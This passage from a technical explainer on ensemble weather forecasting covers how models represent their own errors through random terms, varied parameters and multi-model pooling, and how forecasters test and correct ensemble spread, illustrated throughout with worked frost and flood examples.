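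The distance between the ensemble and the truth also matters less than it appears to. No member comes close to the true state of the whole hemisphere, but a frost forecast concerns only the temperature at one place. Feng and colleagues accept that, for a single quantity, the outcome falls within the range of a well-calibrated 20-member ensemble 19 times in 21.

The claim about Information is weaker. This measure falls when a forecast is damped towards the climate average, as it is when the members are averaged. Suppose a control run's departures from that average are realistic in size and have a correlation of 0.65 with the observed ones, while the ensemble mean's departures have a correlation of 0.75 but are only 80% as large. Information is the square of the product of correlation and relative size, so the control scores 0.42 and the mean 0.36. Multiplying the mean's departures by 1.25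 raises its score to 0.56 without adding anything new about the weather. Rescaling does not change the correlation, and Buizza and colleagues found that the mean had a higher correlation than the control.

Feng and colleagues also argue that the CRPS depends only on the average spread, not on how the spread varies from day to day. A simple case contradicts this. Suppose the forecast error has a standard deviation of 1 °C on half the nights and 3 °C on the others. A forecaster who knows which kind of night it is, and issues the right bell curve each time, has an average CRPS of 1.13 °C. One who issues the same calibrated mixture of the two curves every night scores 1.20 °C. The difference is only about 6%, which may be why changes in spread seem to contribute little in practice.

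Their case holds only at short range, where a dressed control run competes well with an ensemble because the members add error and have not yet diverged enough to show much about the day's uncertainty. This fits the earlier results, in which dressed single runs did about as well as ensembles at short lead times and worse later.

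## Representing errors in the model: random terms, varied parameters and several models

Perturbing the analysis changes only each member's starting state. All the members then run with the same equations, grid and approximate formulas for clouds, so they share any errors these contain. *Model error in weather and climate forecasting*, by Allen, Kettleborough and Stainforth, begins with Wittgenstein's image of a man who buys several copies of the same newspaper to check its news.

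Suppose the grower's ensemble centres on 1.5 °C, with a standard deviation of 2 °C that correctly describes the effect of errors in the starting state. The model makes too much low cloud on some nights, which keeps the ground warm, and too little on others. This adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 1.5 °C. The full error has a standard deviation of √(2² + 1.5²), or 2.5 °C, so the chance of frost is 27%, compared with 23% from the members. The relative gap is larger for rarer events. The chance of a minimum below −3 °C is 3.6%, three times the 1.2% from the members.

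### What the grid leaves out

Palmer splits the model equation into two parts:

dX/dt = G(X) + P(X; α)

G contains the motions that the grid can represent. P is the parametrisation, a set of approximate formulas for everything smaller, and α stands for the constants in those formulas. One common formula, for convection, applies when temperature falls with height so steeply that the air in a grid box should overturn. It moves the box back towards stability over a fixed time, which is one of the constants in α.

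Such a formula assumes that a box holds many small clouds, whose combined effect depends only on the average conditions in the box. This is reasonable for cumulus clouds a few kilometres across in the 100 km boxes that models used in 1999. It is a poor assumption for organised storm complexes, which can be 50 km wide. A box may contain one complex or none, and a complex feeds energy into larger motions, an effect the formula leaves out. Two boxes with identical averages can have very different weather, and a formula that gives one answer for both is wrong for at least one. A finer grid only moves the problem to smaller clouds, because atmospheric motions come in all sizes, with no natural gap at which a grid could stop.

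Allen and colleagues distinguish this random error from systematic error, which arises when observations do not determine the model's constants well enough or when its structure cannot produce the phenomenon at all. They consider random error fairly easy to treat in principle and systematic error much harder.

### How the spread divides in a small model

In a weather model it is difficult to separate the two sources of spread, so Kühbacher, Crommelin and Kilbertus (2026), in *Decomposing Ensemble Spread in Lorenz '96 With Learned Stochastic Parameterizations*, used a small system that Lorenz devised as a simplified atmosphere. It has eight slow variables arranged in a ring, and 32 fast variables attached to each. With the settings in the study, the equation for slow variable k is

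dXₖ/dt = −Xₖ₋₁(Xₖ₋₂ − Xₖ₊₁) − Xₖ + 20 − (sum of its 32 fast variables)

The first term moves disturbances around the ring, the second damps them, and the 20 is a constant forcing. One time unit corresponds to about five days of weather.

The full system plays the part of the real atmosphere. The forecast model contains only the eight slow variables and replaces the last term with an estimate, as a weather model does with its clouds. The team compared several kinds of estimate. The simplest is a cubic curve fitted to the full system, which always gives the same value for the same X. A second scheme adds to this curve a random term e that changes gradually:

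eₜ = a eₜ₋₁ + σ√(1 − a²) zₜ

Here zₜ is a new random draw from a standard bell curve, and the number a is below 1. The closer a is to 1, the longer a random value persists, and the square root keeps the standard deviation at σ. A third scheme has no random term and instead draws the four coefficients of the curve from the range that fits the data. The remaining schemes use neural networks that learn the whole distribution of the missing term for a given state of the ring.

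For each scheme, the team took 300 states of the full system and made 20 perturbed copies of each, with perturbations of 5% of the natural variability. They ran every copy 20 times with different random terms or coefficients, which makes 120,000 runs. This lets them split the variance into parts due to the starting state, the model and the interaction between them. Suppose there are only two starts and two sets of random terms, and the runs end at 0 and 2 from the first start and at 3 and 9 from the second. The total variance is 11.25. The averages for the two starts are 1 and 6, so the starting state accounts for a variance of 6.25. The averages for the two sets of random terms are 1.5 and 5.5, so the model accounts for 4. The remaining 1 is interaction, which arises because changing the random terms shifts the result by 6 from the second start but by only 2 from the first.

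With the plain cubic curve, all the spread came from the starting states. With the gradually changing random term, the model contributed more spread than the starting states in the early days, and the total spread grew fastest. For the random schemes, the interaction between the two sources soon became the largest part of the spread, so their contributions do not simply add up in a chaotic system. This agrees with ECMWF's warning against treating them as separate amounts.

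None of the random terms raised the final spread. Natural variability determines it, and random terms only change how soon an ensemble reaches it. In the full system, runs from neighbouring starts separated quickly for about ten days, and after 15 to 20 days they differed as much as runs from unrelated starts. All the reduced models varied slightly less than the full system, so their final spread was too small whatever perturbations the team used.

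At lead times of 5 and 10 days, the ensembles with the plain curve or the varied coefficients had clearly too little spread for their errors. The ensembles with persistent random terms came closest to matching spread to error. By 15 days, only two schemes still had about the right spread. Both included persistence from the start, and one was the simple cubic curve with its random term. The next table gives the errors of the ensemble mean at 25 days.

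| Estimate of the missing term | Error of ensemble mean | Pattern correlation with the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Cubic curve | 5.30 | 0.19 |
| Cubic curve, varied coefficients | 5.29 | 0.19 |
| Cubic curve with persistent random term | 4.83 | 0.31 |
| Neural network, independent random draws | 4.69 | 0.38 |
| Neural network, persistent random draws | 4.69 | 0.38 |

Always forecasting the long-run average would give an error of about 5.07, the natural standard deviation. At 25 days the first two ensembles did worse, probably because their members were still too alike and their mean kept swinging when it should have settled near the average. Part of the difference between the schemes comes from ensemble size, since 400 random runs give a steadier mean than 20. But with only 20 members for each start, the cubic curve with its random term still had an error of 4.89.

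The neural networks gave better means than the cubic curve, but not better spread. Kühbacher and colleagues think the gain may be small because the system is simple, with a long-run distribution close to a bell curve. The test was also easier than real forecasting because the team could calculate the missing term exactly from the full system, which nobody can do for the real atmosphere.

### Random terms

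ECMWF's first operational version of the idea, as Palmer describes it, multiplies the parametrised part of the equation by a random number:

dX/dt = G(X) + βP(X; α)

The number β comes from a uniform distribution between 0.5 and 1.5, with a standard deviation of 0.29. If the formulas for clouds warm the air at 4 °C a day, the members receive a warming of between 2 and 6 °C a day. Where the formulas change little, as in calm clear air, the perturbation is small too, which fits the idea that the approximations are least certain where they produce the largest changes. But the scheme has no effect if P is zero where a real storm is forming, because any multiple of zero is zero.

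ECMWF used each value of β for a block of neighbouring grid points and for several time steps. Later versions draw the multiplier from a smooth random pattern, which avoids jumps at the edges of the blocks. The values are correlated in time because independent random numbers mostly cancel. Suppose a model adds a random warming rate with a standard deviation of 1 °C a day. If it draws a new value every 15 minutes, the day's 96 values together move the temperature by only about 0.1 °C. A single value held all day moves it by 1 °C, and one whose correlation fades over about six hours moves it by about 0.6 °C. Independent values also cancel in space. Across 100 grid boxes under a storm, they average out to a tenth of their size, so the storm as a whole barely changes. Correlation also makes physical sense, because a storm complex lasts for hours and covers many kilometres, and so does the error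 from misrepresenting it.

Palmer shows how large the effect can be with four two-day ECMWF runs for the seas near Australia. The runs had identical starting states and differed only in their random numbers. Of two tropical depressions in the region, the western one became an intense cyclone in one run, the eastern one in another, both in the third and neither in the fourth. Palmer calls the example rather extreme, but it shows that an ensemble with one fixed set of formulas can give a confident forecast of a cyclone whose growth depends on details below the grid scale.

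Random terms also alter the equation for the probability density. For the simplest kind, with no persistence and a variance that grows by Γ per day, the Liouville equation becomes the Fokker–Planck equation:

∂ρ/∂t + ∇·(ρF) = (Γ/2)∇²ρ

The left side is unchanged, and the term on the right spreads the density out even when the starting state is known exactly. Suppose the random term alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.32 °C in one day. If small errors double every two days, the model amplifies each day's noise as it would a starting error, and after four days the standard deviation from the noise is about 1.5 °C. This is the size of the model error missing from the grower's ensemble at the start of this section. The equation does not describe real schemes exactly, because their random terms depend on the model's state and persist in time.

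Allen and colleagues report that ECMWF's random terms made its medium-range ensemble more representative of the weather that occurred, but the terms do little to correct systematic error. β averages 1, so if the formulas make nights in the valley 1 °C too warm, the members will still scatter around a value that is too warm.

### Varied parameters

A perturbed-parameter ensemble gives each member its own set of constants, usually for the whole run. One member might take an hour to remove an unstable layer, and another three hours. In Palmer's view, random terms represent how cloud effects vary around their average, while varied constants represent uncertainty about the average itself. He argues for using both methods together.

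In the Lorenz system, varying the coefficients made almost no difference. The ensemble had the same error as the plain curve to within 0.01, and the variation produced no noticeable spread until about 15 days. The team had fitted the coefficients to the equivalent of some 40 years of weather, which left so little doubt about them that every draw gave nearly the same curve. More data would have narrowed the range of coefficients further without reducing the scatter of the true values around the curve, so varying the constants is no substitute for adding random terms. The experiment is a weak test of varied constants in weather models, where observations may leave the constants much less certain.

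Modellers also have to choose a range for each constant. For errors in the starting state, statistics of instruments and short forecasts give at least a rough distribution to sample from. Allen and colleagues point out that no such distribution exists for models, because there is no objective way to measure how far apart two versions are. For example, comparing the results is the only way to tell whether doubling the time for convection is a bigger change than halving the speed at which ice crystals fall. A centre can run a sensible collection of versions, but it cannot draw a representative sample from all possible models. Doubling the range for each constant will increase both the spread and the forecast probability of a rare event.

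Versions of one model also share the same structure. The Canadian ensemble of the 1990s used versions of two models instead, which required the staff time already mentioned.

### Pooling several models

A multi-model ensemble combines the forecasts of several centres, each with its own model, analysis and perturbations. Forecasters usually put the members on a common grid and count each one once. *A global evaluation of multi‐model ensemble tropical cyclone track probability forecasts* describes one such ensemble, with 108 members from the Met Office, ECMWF and the US centre. In this ensemble, the probability that a cyclone will affect a place is the share of members in which it passes within 120 km of that place during the next seven days.

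Giving every member equal weight favours centres with larger ensembles. Suppose frost occurs at the orchard in 10 of 51 ECMWF members, 12 of 24 from the Met Office, 6 of 21 from the United States and 9 of 21 from Canada. Pooling all the members gives a frost probability of 37/117, or 32%. Giving each centre equal weight would raise it to 35%.

Before pooling, forecasters usually remove each model's bias. Hagedorn, Buizza and colleagues (2012), in *Comparing TIGGE multimodel forecasts with reforecast-calibrated ECMWF ensemble forecasts*, did this for temperature near the ground with the forecasts that had verified in the previous 30 days. At each grid point and lead time, the correction is

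c = (1/30) Σ (vᵢ − eᵢ)

where eᵢ is the ensemble mean for day i and vᵢ the temperature that followed. If the mean has been 0.8 °C too warm on average, every member comes down by 0.8 °C. The members keep their distances from one another, so the step changes the centre of the ensemble but not its spread. Without it, a constant difference between two models would widen the pool every day, as if it were uncertainty about the weather. The pool itself gained least from the correction in this study, because the biases of its members already partly cancelled.

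### Why a pool can beat its best model

Suppose the ensemble means of two models have errors with a standard deviation of 2 °C and a correlation of 0.5, while the members of each model have a spread of only 1 °C. Both ensembles are badly overconfident. Averaging the two means lowers the error variance from 4 to 3, since the errors that the models do not share partly cancel. Pooling the members raises the ensemble variance by the same amount, from 1 to 2, because the two means differ from day to day and their distance from the midpoint has a mean square of 1. The spread therefore rises from 1 to √2, or 1.41 °C, while the error falls from 2 to 1.73 °C.

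The table gives the average CRPS for this example, with large ensembles and bell-shaped errors. In the rows marked "corrected", the forecaster has first widened the model's spread to the right 2 °C. The poorer model in the last row has an error of 3 °C and a spread of 1 °C, and its errors have a correlation of 0.6 with those of the other model.

| Forecast | CRPS (°C) |
|---|---|
| One overconfident model | 1.22 |
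| One corrected model | 1.13 |
| Pool of two overconfident models | 1.01 |
| Pool of two corrected models | 1.00 |
| Corrected model pooled with a poorer one | 1.31 |

Pooling the overconfident models improves the score by 17%. Correcting the spread of one model gives less than half of that improvement. The rest comes from the models' errors cancelling, which correcting a single model's spread cannot reproduce. But if the two models' errors were almost perfectly correlated, there would be almost no cancellation, and correcting the spread would improve the score about as much as pooling.

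Pooling widens every forecast, even those that are already wide enough. The pool of two corrected models has a spread of 2.24 °C but an error of only 1.73 °C. It still forecasts better than either model alone, but the grower would find its probabilities too cautious.

The last row shows when pooling does harm. The CRPS of a pool is never worse than the average score of its models, because squaring the gap between two curves penalises large gaps disproportionately. Beating the best model is harder. If one well-calibrated model is clearly better than the others, their errors can worsen the pooled forecast more than their independence improves it.

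### Weights

Giving more weight to the better model seems an obvious remedy. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, trace the standard formula to Bates and Granger, who published it in 1969. For two unbiased forecasts whose errors have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation r, the weight on the first that gives the smallest squared error is

w = (σ₂² − rσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

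and the second gets 1 − w. For the models in the last row of the table, w is 0.93. The combined forecast has an error of 1.99 °C, against 2 °C for the better model alone and 2.25 °C for an equal average. The poorer model adds almost nothing here even with the ideal weight. When r is larger than σ₁/σ₂, the ideal weight on the poorer model is negative.

Simple averages are very hard to beat in practice, which researchers call the forecast combination puzzle, according to Wang and colleagues. In the M4 competition, published in 2020, an equal-weight combination came third for yearly series. One explanation is that forecasters have to estimate the weights from past errors. Suppose seven equally good seasonal models have error variances of 4 and error correlations of 0.8. An equal average has an error variance of 3.3, but weights estimated from 40 past winters would raise this to about 3.9 on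 new winters, losing most of the gain from averaging. Equal weights are exactly right in this example, but estimating the weights would add about as much error if the models differed a little.

Wang and colleagues also explain why the gains are often modest. Errors cancel best when forecasts fall on opposite sides of the outcome, and this is rare when forecasters use overlapping data and similar methods. Weather centres share most of their observations and much of their science. (Climate models also share ancestors and code, which matters more there because no archive of outcomes can reveal it.)

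### Seasonal forecasts and the DEMETER project

Seasonal forecasting is well suited to pooling because the archives are too short to correct each model thoroughly or to identify the best one. The European project DEMETER tested the idea between 2000 and 2003 (Hagedorn, 2010, *The TIGGE experience*). It combined seven models of the atmosphere and ocean, with nine members each, into a pooled forecast of 63 members. The groups ran the models over past decades, so they could compare the forecasts with what had happened.

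The pool proved the most reliable choice overall. Hagedorn and colleagues quote a 2005 analysis that attributed its success to combining models that were skilful and independent, with different strengths and weaknesses. Individual models did better for particular regions or quantities, but no model was best at nearly everything, and a forecaster could not easily have picked the right one in advance. Pooling is valuable in those conditions because it reliably avoids the worst choice, even if it is not always the best.

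Individual models still need improving even when their forecasts are pooled. *Evaluating seasonal forecast improvements over the past two decades* found the clearest gains in the newest generation of models, broadly in line with their finer atmospheric grids. Outside the tropics, the gains were patchy in places such as Eurasia. Pools of models, which are closer to what forecasting centres use in practice, also improved.

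### The TIGGE archive

For forecasts of up to two weeks, the main evidence comes from TIGGE, a shared archive that has received ensembles from weather centres around the world since October 2006. *TIGGE at 20* (Lock, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026) reports that 13 global centres supply it and that its current phase runs until 2028. Its founders wanted to combine ensembles, correct their systematic errors and learn how errors in observations, starting states and models each contribute to forecast error. According to ECMWF, its ensembles have between 12 and 51 members and typically run for 10 to 15 days.

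In medium-range forecasting, unlike the seasonal case, one system was clearly ahead. In the winter of 2008–09, nine ensembles forecast the temperature about 1.5 km up over the northern hemisphere. Measured by the CRPS, the weakest was no better than the long-run distribution of temperatures by day five, while the best kept some advantage until about day 15. Hagedorn and colleagues asked whether adding weaker systems to the best one, ECMWF's, would improve it.

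| Forecast | Members | Compared with the raw ECMWF ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Pool of all nine systems | 248 | no significant gain after day two |
| Pool of the best four (ECMWF, UK, US, Canada) | 117 | better |
| Pools of three of the four, without ECMWF | 66 | no better |
| ECMWF ensemble, statistically corrected | 51 | better, and equal or superior to the pool of four |

Adding 131 members from five weaker systems removed most of the gain achieved by the best four, much as adding the poorer model did in the invented example. Choosing four systems out of nine is a crude form of weighting that gives the other five a weight of zero.

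Hagedorn (2010), in *On the relative benefits of TIGGE multi-model forecasts and reforecast-calibrated EPS forecasts*, looked at why the pool of four did well. For temperatures near the ground, each system had far too little spread for its error. Pooling reduced the error slightly in the first days, but it mainly changed the spread, which matched the error much better up to day six. Much of the benefit therefore came from widening overconfident forecasts, which a centre can also do with statistics.

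ECMWF could correct its ensemble because every week it ran its current model for the same date in each of the previous 18 years. Using the five nearest weeks gave 90 pairs of forecast and outcome at each point. With five members for each past date, this took 90 extra runs a week, about an eighth of the number in its twice-daily ensemble. The correction uses a kind of regression to adjust both the centre and the spread. For temperatures 1.5 km up, the corrected ensemble was slightly better than the pool at short lead times and slightly worse at longer ones, but the differences were not statistically significant. For temperatures near the ground, it was better than the pool at long lead times. Hagedorn cautions that forecasts so far ahead have little skill, so the improvement might not lead to better decisions.

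The study checked the forecasts mainly against ECMWF's own reconstruction of past weather, which probably favoured ECMWF at short lead times. The conclusions hardly changed when the team repeated the comparison with an American reconstruction and with station readings. The pool also had an advantage, because it had 117 members instead of 51. A calibrated ensemble of M members has an average CRPS 1 + 1/M times that of an unlimited one, so the extra members lower the CRPS by about 1%.

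The results cover only the systems of 2008 and 2009, outside the tropics. The lead of the best centre, the number of strong competitors and the quality of each centre's spread may all have changed since. More generally, pooling competes poorly with a single system that is the best, has a long archive from its current model, and is easy to correct. A centre without such an archive gains more from adding other centres' ensemble members.

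The United States and Canada made this exchange routine with the North American Ensemble Forecast System, which their weather services began planning in February 2003 and launched with Mexico in November 2004. In its 2016 form it combined 20 perturbed members and a control run from each of the two modelling centres, twice a day, for forecasts up to 16 days ahead. Each country gets 42 runs while computing only 21, and because the ensembles are the same size, the pool gives both models equal weight. Forecasters receive the mean, the standard deviation and the values that the outcome has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of staying below. The TIGGE results suggest keeping expectations of such a pool modest, since in 2008–09 even the US, Canadian and British ensembles together did not beat ECMWF's alone. But the relevant comparison for the two services is with their own separate ensembles, both of which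 had too little spread.

### Rain from an ensemble, a river from one model

An ensemble of river forecasts can look complete even when it leaves out the errors in the river model. Hydrologists often run a river model once for each member of a rainfall ensemble and count how many of the resulting flows exceed the flood level. With 50 members, the 50 flows differ only because the rainfall differs, since every run uses the same river model with the same soil, snow and constants.

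Suppose the members average 40 mm of rain over a river basin, with a standard deviation of 10 mm, and half of the rain runs off into the river in the river model. The runoff then averages 20 mm with a standard deviation of 5 mm. If the river floods when runoff exceeds 30 mm, the chance of a flood is 2.3%. But the true share of rain that runs off depends on how wet the soil is, which hydrologists know only roughly. If that share has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points around one half, the chance of a flood rises to about 11%. A town that can protect itself for a tenth of its possible loss should act in the second case but not in the first. Neither adding members nor perfecting the rainfall ensemble would reveal this difference.

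The hydrologists can use the same remedies as weather centres. They can run the river model several times for each rainfall member, with different soil states and constants, or use more than one river model. With 50 rainfall members and ten versions, this takes 500 runs, which is feasible because river models usually need much less computing than weather models. The hydrologists can also add the river model's past errors to each flow. They should measure these errors in runs driven by observed rain, because errors from runs driven by forecast rain already include the rainfall uncertainty, which would then be included twice. One of the key questions for HEPEX, an international network of hydrologists and meteorologists that started in 2004, is still how to adapt river ensembles to account for every source of uncertainty.

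## Testing and correcting ensemble spread

The 50 river flows in the flood example look equally plausible with and without the river model's own errors, so forecasters have to compare many past ensembles with what happened to detect a missing source of error. In a perfect ensemble, the truth is one more draw from the distribution that produced the members. Most of the tests that weather centres use check one consequence of this property.

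### Spread against error

Suppose that on one night the M members and the true temperature are independent draws from a distribution with mean μ and variance σ². As with Leith's random samples, the squared error of the ensemble mean then averages σ² + σ²/M, one part from the truth and the other from the members' average. Forecasters do not know σ², but they can estimate it from the members:

s² = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (M − 1)

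Here xᵢ is a member and x̄ the ensemble mean. Dividing by M − 1 makes s² equal to σ² on average. The distribution changes from night to night, but the same reasoning applies to each night, so over many nights, with y as the truth,

average of (x̄ − y)² = (1 + 1/M) × average of s²

This spread-error relation does not require the forecast distribution to be a bell curve. With 50 members the factor is 1.02, so an ensemble with a constant spread of 1.5 °C should have a root-mean-square error of 1.51 °C. Leutbecher and Palmer divide by M when calculating the variance, which changes the factor to (M + 1)/(M − 1). With ten members that is 1.22. A forecaster who divided by M and forgot the factor would conclude that a perfect ensemble had about 10% too little spread.

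The relation should also hold within any group of nights selected by spread. Leutbecher and Palmer used this to test whether ECMWF's spread indicated how uncertain a particular day's forecast was. They took 89 forecasts of the 500 hPa height from February to April 2006 and sorted the values at all grid points into 20 equal groups by spread. Five days ahead, the error in the group with the largest spread was about 4.5 times that in the group with the smallest. Some of this contrast arises because errors are always larger in some places, which a dressed run would also capture. After they divided out each place's average spread, the ratio was still about 2.7. Two days ahead, the spread was a poorer guide and exaggerated the differences in error. Errors were smaller than the spread where the spread was large, and larger where it was small.

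A large spread on a single night only means that a large error is possible. Even in a perfect ensemble, spread and error are therefore fairly weakly correlated from night to night, and forecasters have to average over groups of nights to compare them. These averages need many cases. With bell-shaped errors, 90 independent nights at one station give the root-mean-square error to within about 7%, so one season is not enough to tell whether the spread is 5% too small.

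### Ranking the truth among the members

If the truth is one more draw from the same distribution as the ensemble members, it is equally likely to take any place when ranked among them. Fifty members leave 51 places, from colder than every member to warmer than every member, each with a probability of 1/51. A rank histogram counts how often the truth took each place over many forecasts. For a perfect ensemble, it is flat apart from chance variation.

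The two end places together have a probability of 2/(M + 1), or 3.9% for 50 members. The truth should therefore fall outside the ensemble about once in 26 nights, and an occasional miss is not evidence of a fault. By the same rule, a perfect ensemble's range contains the outcome with probability (M − 1)/(M + 1), so *Statistical versus machine learning-based spatial interpolation of post-processed ensemble weather forecasts* (2026) compares a raw ensemble's range with intervals that should have that coverage.

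When the spread is too small, the truth falls in the end places too often and the histogram is U-shaped. If the members have a spread of 1 °C and the truth scatters around their centre with a standard deviation of 2 °C, it falls outside the range of 50 members about 27% of the time. A domed histogram suggests too much spread, since the truth falls near the middle too often. A sloped histogram suggests bias. If the members are too warm, for example, the truth ranks among the coldest values too often.

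These shapes can have other causes. An ensemble that runs too warm in winter and too cold in summer gives a U-shaped histogram over the whole year, even if its spread is right in both seasons. Correcting the bias in each season would fix this, while adding spread would make the forecasts needlessly vague.

### Good spread with poor forecasts

Drawing 50 temperatures from past records for the date also produces a flat histogram, though the forecast contains no information specific to tonight. Faults can cancel, so an ensemble can pass both tests even though its probabilities are wrong.

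Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, construct an example in which spread matches error and the rank histogram is flat, even though the members vary twice as much from day to day as the real weather. The true temperature has a standard deviation of 1 °C around its normal value, and each member has a standard deviation of 2 °C. The covariance is 3.3 °C² between any two members and 1.8 °C² between each member and the truth. The variance among the members on a given day is then 4 − 3.3 = 0.7 °C². For a large ensemble, the mean squared error of the ensemble mean is 1 + 3.3 − 2 × 1.8, also 0.7 °C². Spread and error are the square roots of these values, so both are 0.84 °C.

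The forecasts are nevertheless poor. When the members average 3 °C above normal, the truth averages only 1.6 °C above and lies among the coolest members. When the members centre on the normal value, the truth stays much closer to normal than they do. The probabilities for unusually warm days are far too high, so the ensemble is unreliable for forecasting heat.

Dirkson and Buehner found a similar pattern in Canada's operational 20-member ensemble. They examined five-day forecasts of the temperature at 925 hPa, less than a kilometre up, over the southeastern United States during one summer. After they removed the average bias, spread and error matched and the rank histogram was nearly flat. But the members' temperatures varied too much from day to day, and the ensemble still forecast the warmest 5% of temperatures too often.

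A U-shaped histogram can mislead more seriously, by making an ensemble appear to need more spread when the right correction is to reduce it. Suppose that the members again vary twice as much as the truth, but have a correlation of 0.9 both with one another and with the truth. The spread is 0.63 °C and the error 1.0 °C, so a forecaster might add random noise to the members until their spread reached 1.0 °C. This would match the spread to the error without reducing the error. Halving each member's departure from normal instead reduces both the spread and the error to 0.32 °C.

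Dirkson and Buehner recommend checking separately whether the members have the right average, whether they vary as much as the truth over the season, and whether they correlate with one another as strongly as with the truth. The last check sometimes fails because the ensemble mean correlates better with the real weather than with its own members, a pattern known as the signal-to-noise paradox. Roberts and Vitart (2024), in *Ensemble reliability and the signal-to-noise paradox in ECMWF subseasonal forecasts*, connect this paradox to the ratio of spread to error and other measures of reliability.

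### Checking probabilities against frequencies

A reliability diagram tests the probabilities for one event. The grower collects all nights on which 8 of the 50 members had frost, finds the fraction of those nights when frost occurred, and plots it against the forecast probability of 16%. Repeating this for every count from 0 to 50 gives a curve that follows the diagonal if the ensemble is reliable. An overconfident ensemble gives a curve that is too flat, because the event happens more often than forecast at low probabilities and less often at high ones.

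A small ensemble produces some of this flattening even when its members are statistically perfect. Suppose the true chance of frost were 16% every night. In an ensemble of eight, the number of members showing frost would still vary by chance, from none to four. Frost would follow 16% of the time whatever the count, so the curve would be horizontal. In real forecasts the true probability varies from night to night, which restores most of the slope but not all of it.

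The diagram requires a large archive. If frost occurs on 21% of the nights with a 16% forecast, the grower needs about 265 such nights for the gap to be twice the standard error. Forecasters therefore usually group neighbouring probabilities and pool many stations, but pooling stations can hide opposite faults at different places.

No test can show that tonight's 16% chance of frost was wrong. *On Some Aspects of Ensemble Prediction* (Talagrand, Candille and Descamps, 2009) explains that a probability, unlike a temperature, can't be measured afterward. Tomorrow the grower will know tonight's minimum, but not what the chance of frost was. Talagrand concludes that only collections of forecasts can be tested, except in extreme cases, such as when a very narrow distribution misses the outcome by a wide margin.

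Collecting enough forecasts to test the probabilities of rare events may take longer than a model stays in use. Talagrand and colleagues estimate that checking a forecast probability of 1% for an event that happens about four times a year takes ten years of daily ten-day forecasts, and that checking a probability of 0.2% takes 50 years. They therefore doubt that very large ensembles would bring a verifiable benefit for such events. Larger ensembles may still give better probabilities, as the sampling calculations for 50 members suggest, but the evidence would have to come from theory or from pooling data from many places.

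Probability forecasts for whole weather maps are even harder to check. Talagrand and colleagues consider a five-member ensemble and two thresholds at each of 165 grid points over the North Atlantic. About 10²¹⁸ different forecasts are possible, but three winters provide only about 450 cases. Forecasters can test the probabilities at each point, or for a few chosen combinations, but not the full joint distribution.

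### A fair score for small ensembles

The CRPS penalises an ensemble for having few members. Its second term, half the average distance between two draws, counts the cases in which both draws pick the same member and the distance is zero. These zeros make the typical distance look too small, and the fair CRPS leaves them out of the average:

fair CRPS = (1/M) Σ|xᵢ − y| − [1/(2M(M − 1))] ΣΣ|xᵢ − xⱼ|

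The double sum runs over all pairs of members, and the ordinary score has M² in place of M(M − 1). In the earlier example with three members, using M(M − 1) raises the average distance between two draws from 1.78 to 2.67 °C, which lowers the score from 1.11 to 0.67 °C.

If the members are independent draws, the fair score equals, on average, the score of an unlimited ensemble from the same distribution. That makes it suitable for comparing a 20-member system with a 50-member one, or for judging whether a model change helped when the test had only a few members. It is less suitable for telling the grower which forecast to buy, because the grower receives the actual members, with their sampling error, and the ordinary CRPS measures their quality. The fair score can also look odd on a single night. With two members, it is zero whenever the outcome lies between them.

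### Errors in the verifying observations

All these tests need the truth, and forecasters have only measurements. If the verifying observation o has an error of variance σₒ² that is independent of the forecast, the spread-error relation becomes

average of (x̄ − o)² = (1 + 1/M) × average of s² + σₒ²

Suppose the grower's thermometer has an error of 0.5 °C. The orchard's temperature also differs from the average over the model's grid square, because cold air collects in the valley, and this difference varies from night to night with a standard deviation of 0.75 °C. Together they add 0.81 °C² to the variance of the apparent forecast error. If the ensemble is perfect for the grid square and has a spread of 1.5 °C, its apparent error is 1.75 °C, and the spread seems 14% too small. At a shorter lead time, with a spread of 0.75 °C, it seems 36% too small. Observation error therefore distorts the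 comparison more at short lead times, when forecasts are more accurate.

A fair test of the ensemble should subtract the thermometer's error, because that error has no effect on the fruit. A forecast for the orchard has to include the difference between the orchard and the grid square, which affects the fruit. Without it, an ensemble can be right about the grid square and still give the grower too narrow a range of temperatures.

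Checking a forecast against the centre's own analysis avoids the mismatch between grid and station. But the analysis shares some of the model's errors, so the forecast looks better than it is during the first few days. Dirkson and Buehner used a five-day lead time partly because forecast errors are by then much larger than analysis errors.

*Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) describes a machine-learned ensemble whose ratio of spread to error depended on where it was measured. On the grid, the ratio averaged 0.96 over lead times of one to ten days, where 1 is perfect. At weather stations, versions tuned for station forecasts had ratios of 0.84 to 0.93 for temperature and 0.80 to 0.97 for wind. The paper attributes part of the shortfall to the system's last step, which converts grid values into station values without adding uncertainty.

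*WeatherNext 3* (2026) reports a related result for Google's machine-learned model of that name. A component that learned directly from station readings improved the CRPS for temperature at stations it had not learned from, by up to 40% over the ECMWF ensemble at short lead times and by up to 30% over the previous version of Google's model. Much of the gain thus seems to come from forecasting the station instead of the grid square, and statistically correcting the ECMWF ensemble would probably achieve part of it.

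### How well operational spread matches error

*Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) compared the spread and error of the ECMWF ensemble for the northern hemisphere outside the tropics in the winter of 2024–25. The two matched very well for 500 hPa height. For temperature at 850 hPa, about 1.5 km up, the spread was too small, and the shortfall was larger than in previous winters.

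They also sorted the forecasts by spread, as Leutbecher and Palmer had done. One day ahead, the spread of the ECMWF ensemble and of other centres' ensembles was only a moderate guide to where and when errors would be large. Six days ahead, it was generally a good guide, and ECMWF's was among the best. A dressed run cannot supply this guidance, which is least trustworthy at the short lead times when dressed runs perform best.

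A model upgrade in November 2024 raised the spread near the ground. ECMWF changed its random terms to perturb individual constants inside the cloud and turbulence formulas instead of multiplying the formulas' combined output. For northern winters, the upgrade improved the CRPS for temperature near the ground by 11% one day ahead and 2% ten days ahead, and for wind near the ground by 12% and 6%. Better use of observations and a better land model also contributed, so these gains were not due to spread alone. Haiden and colleagues add that the wind spread rose so much that individual members sometimes gave rather extreme scenarios, and that ECMWF would probably reduce it again.

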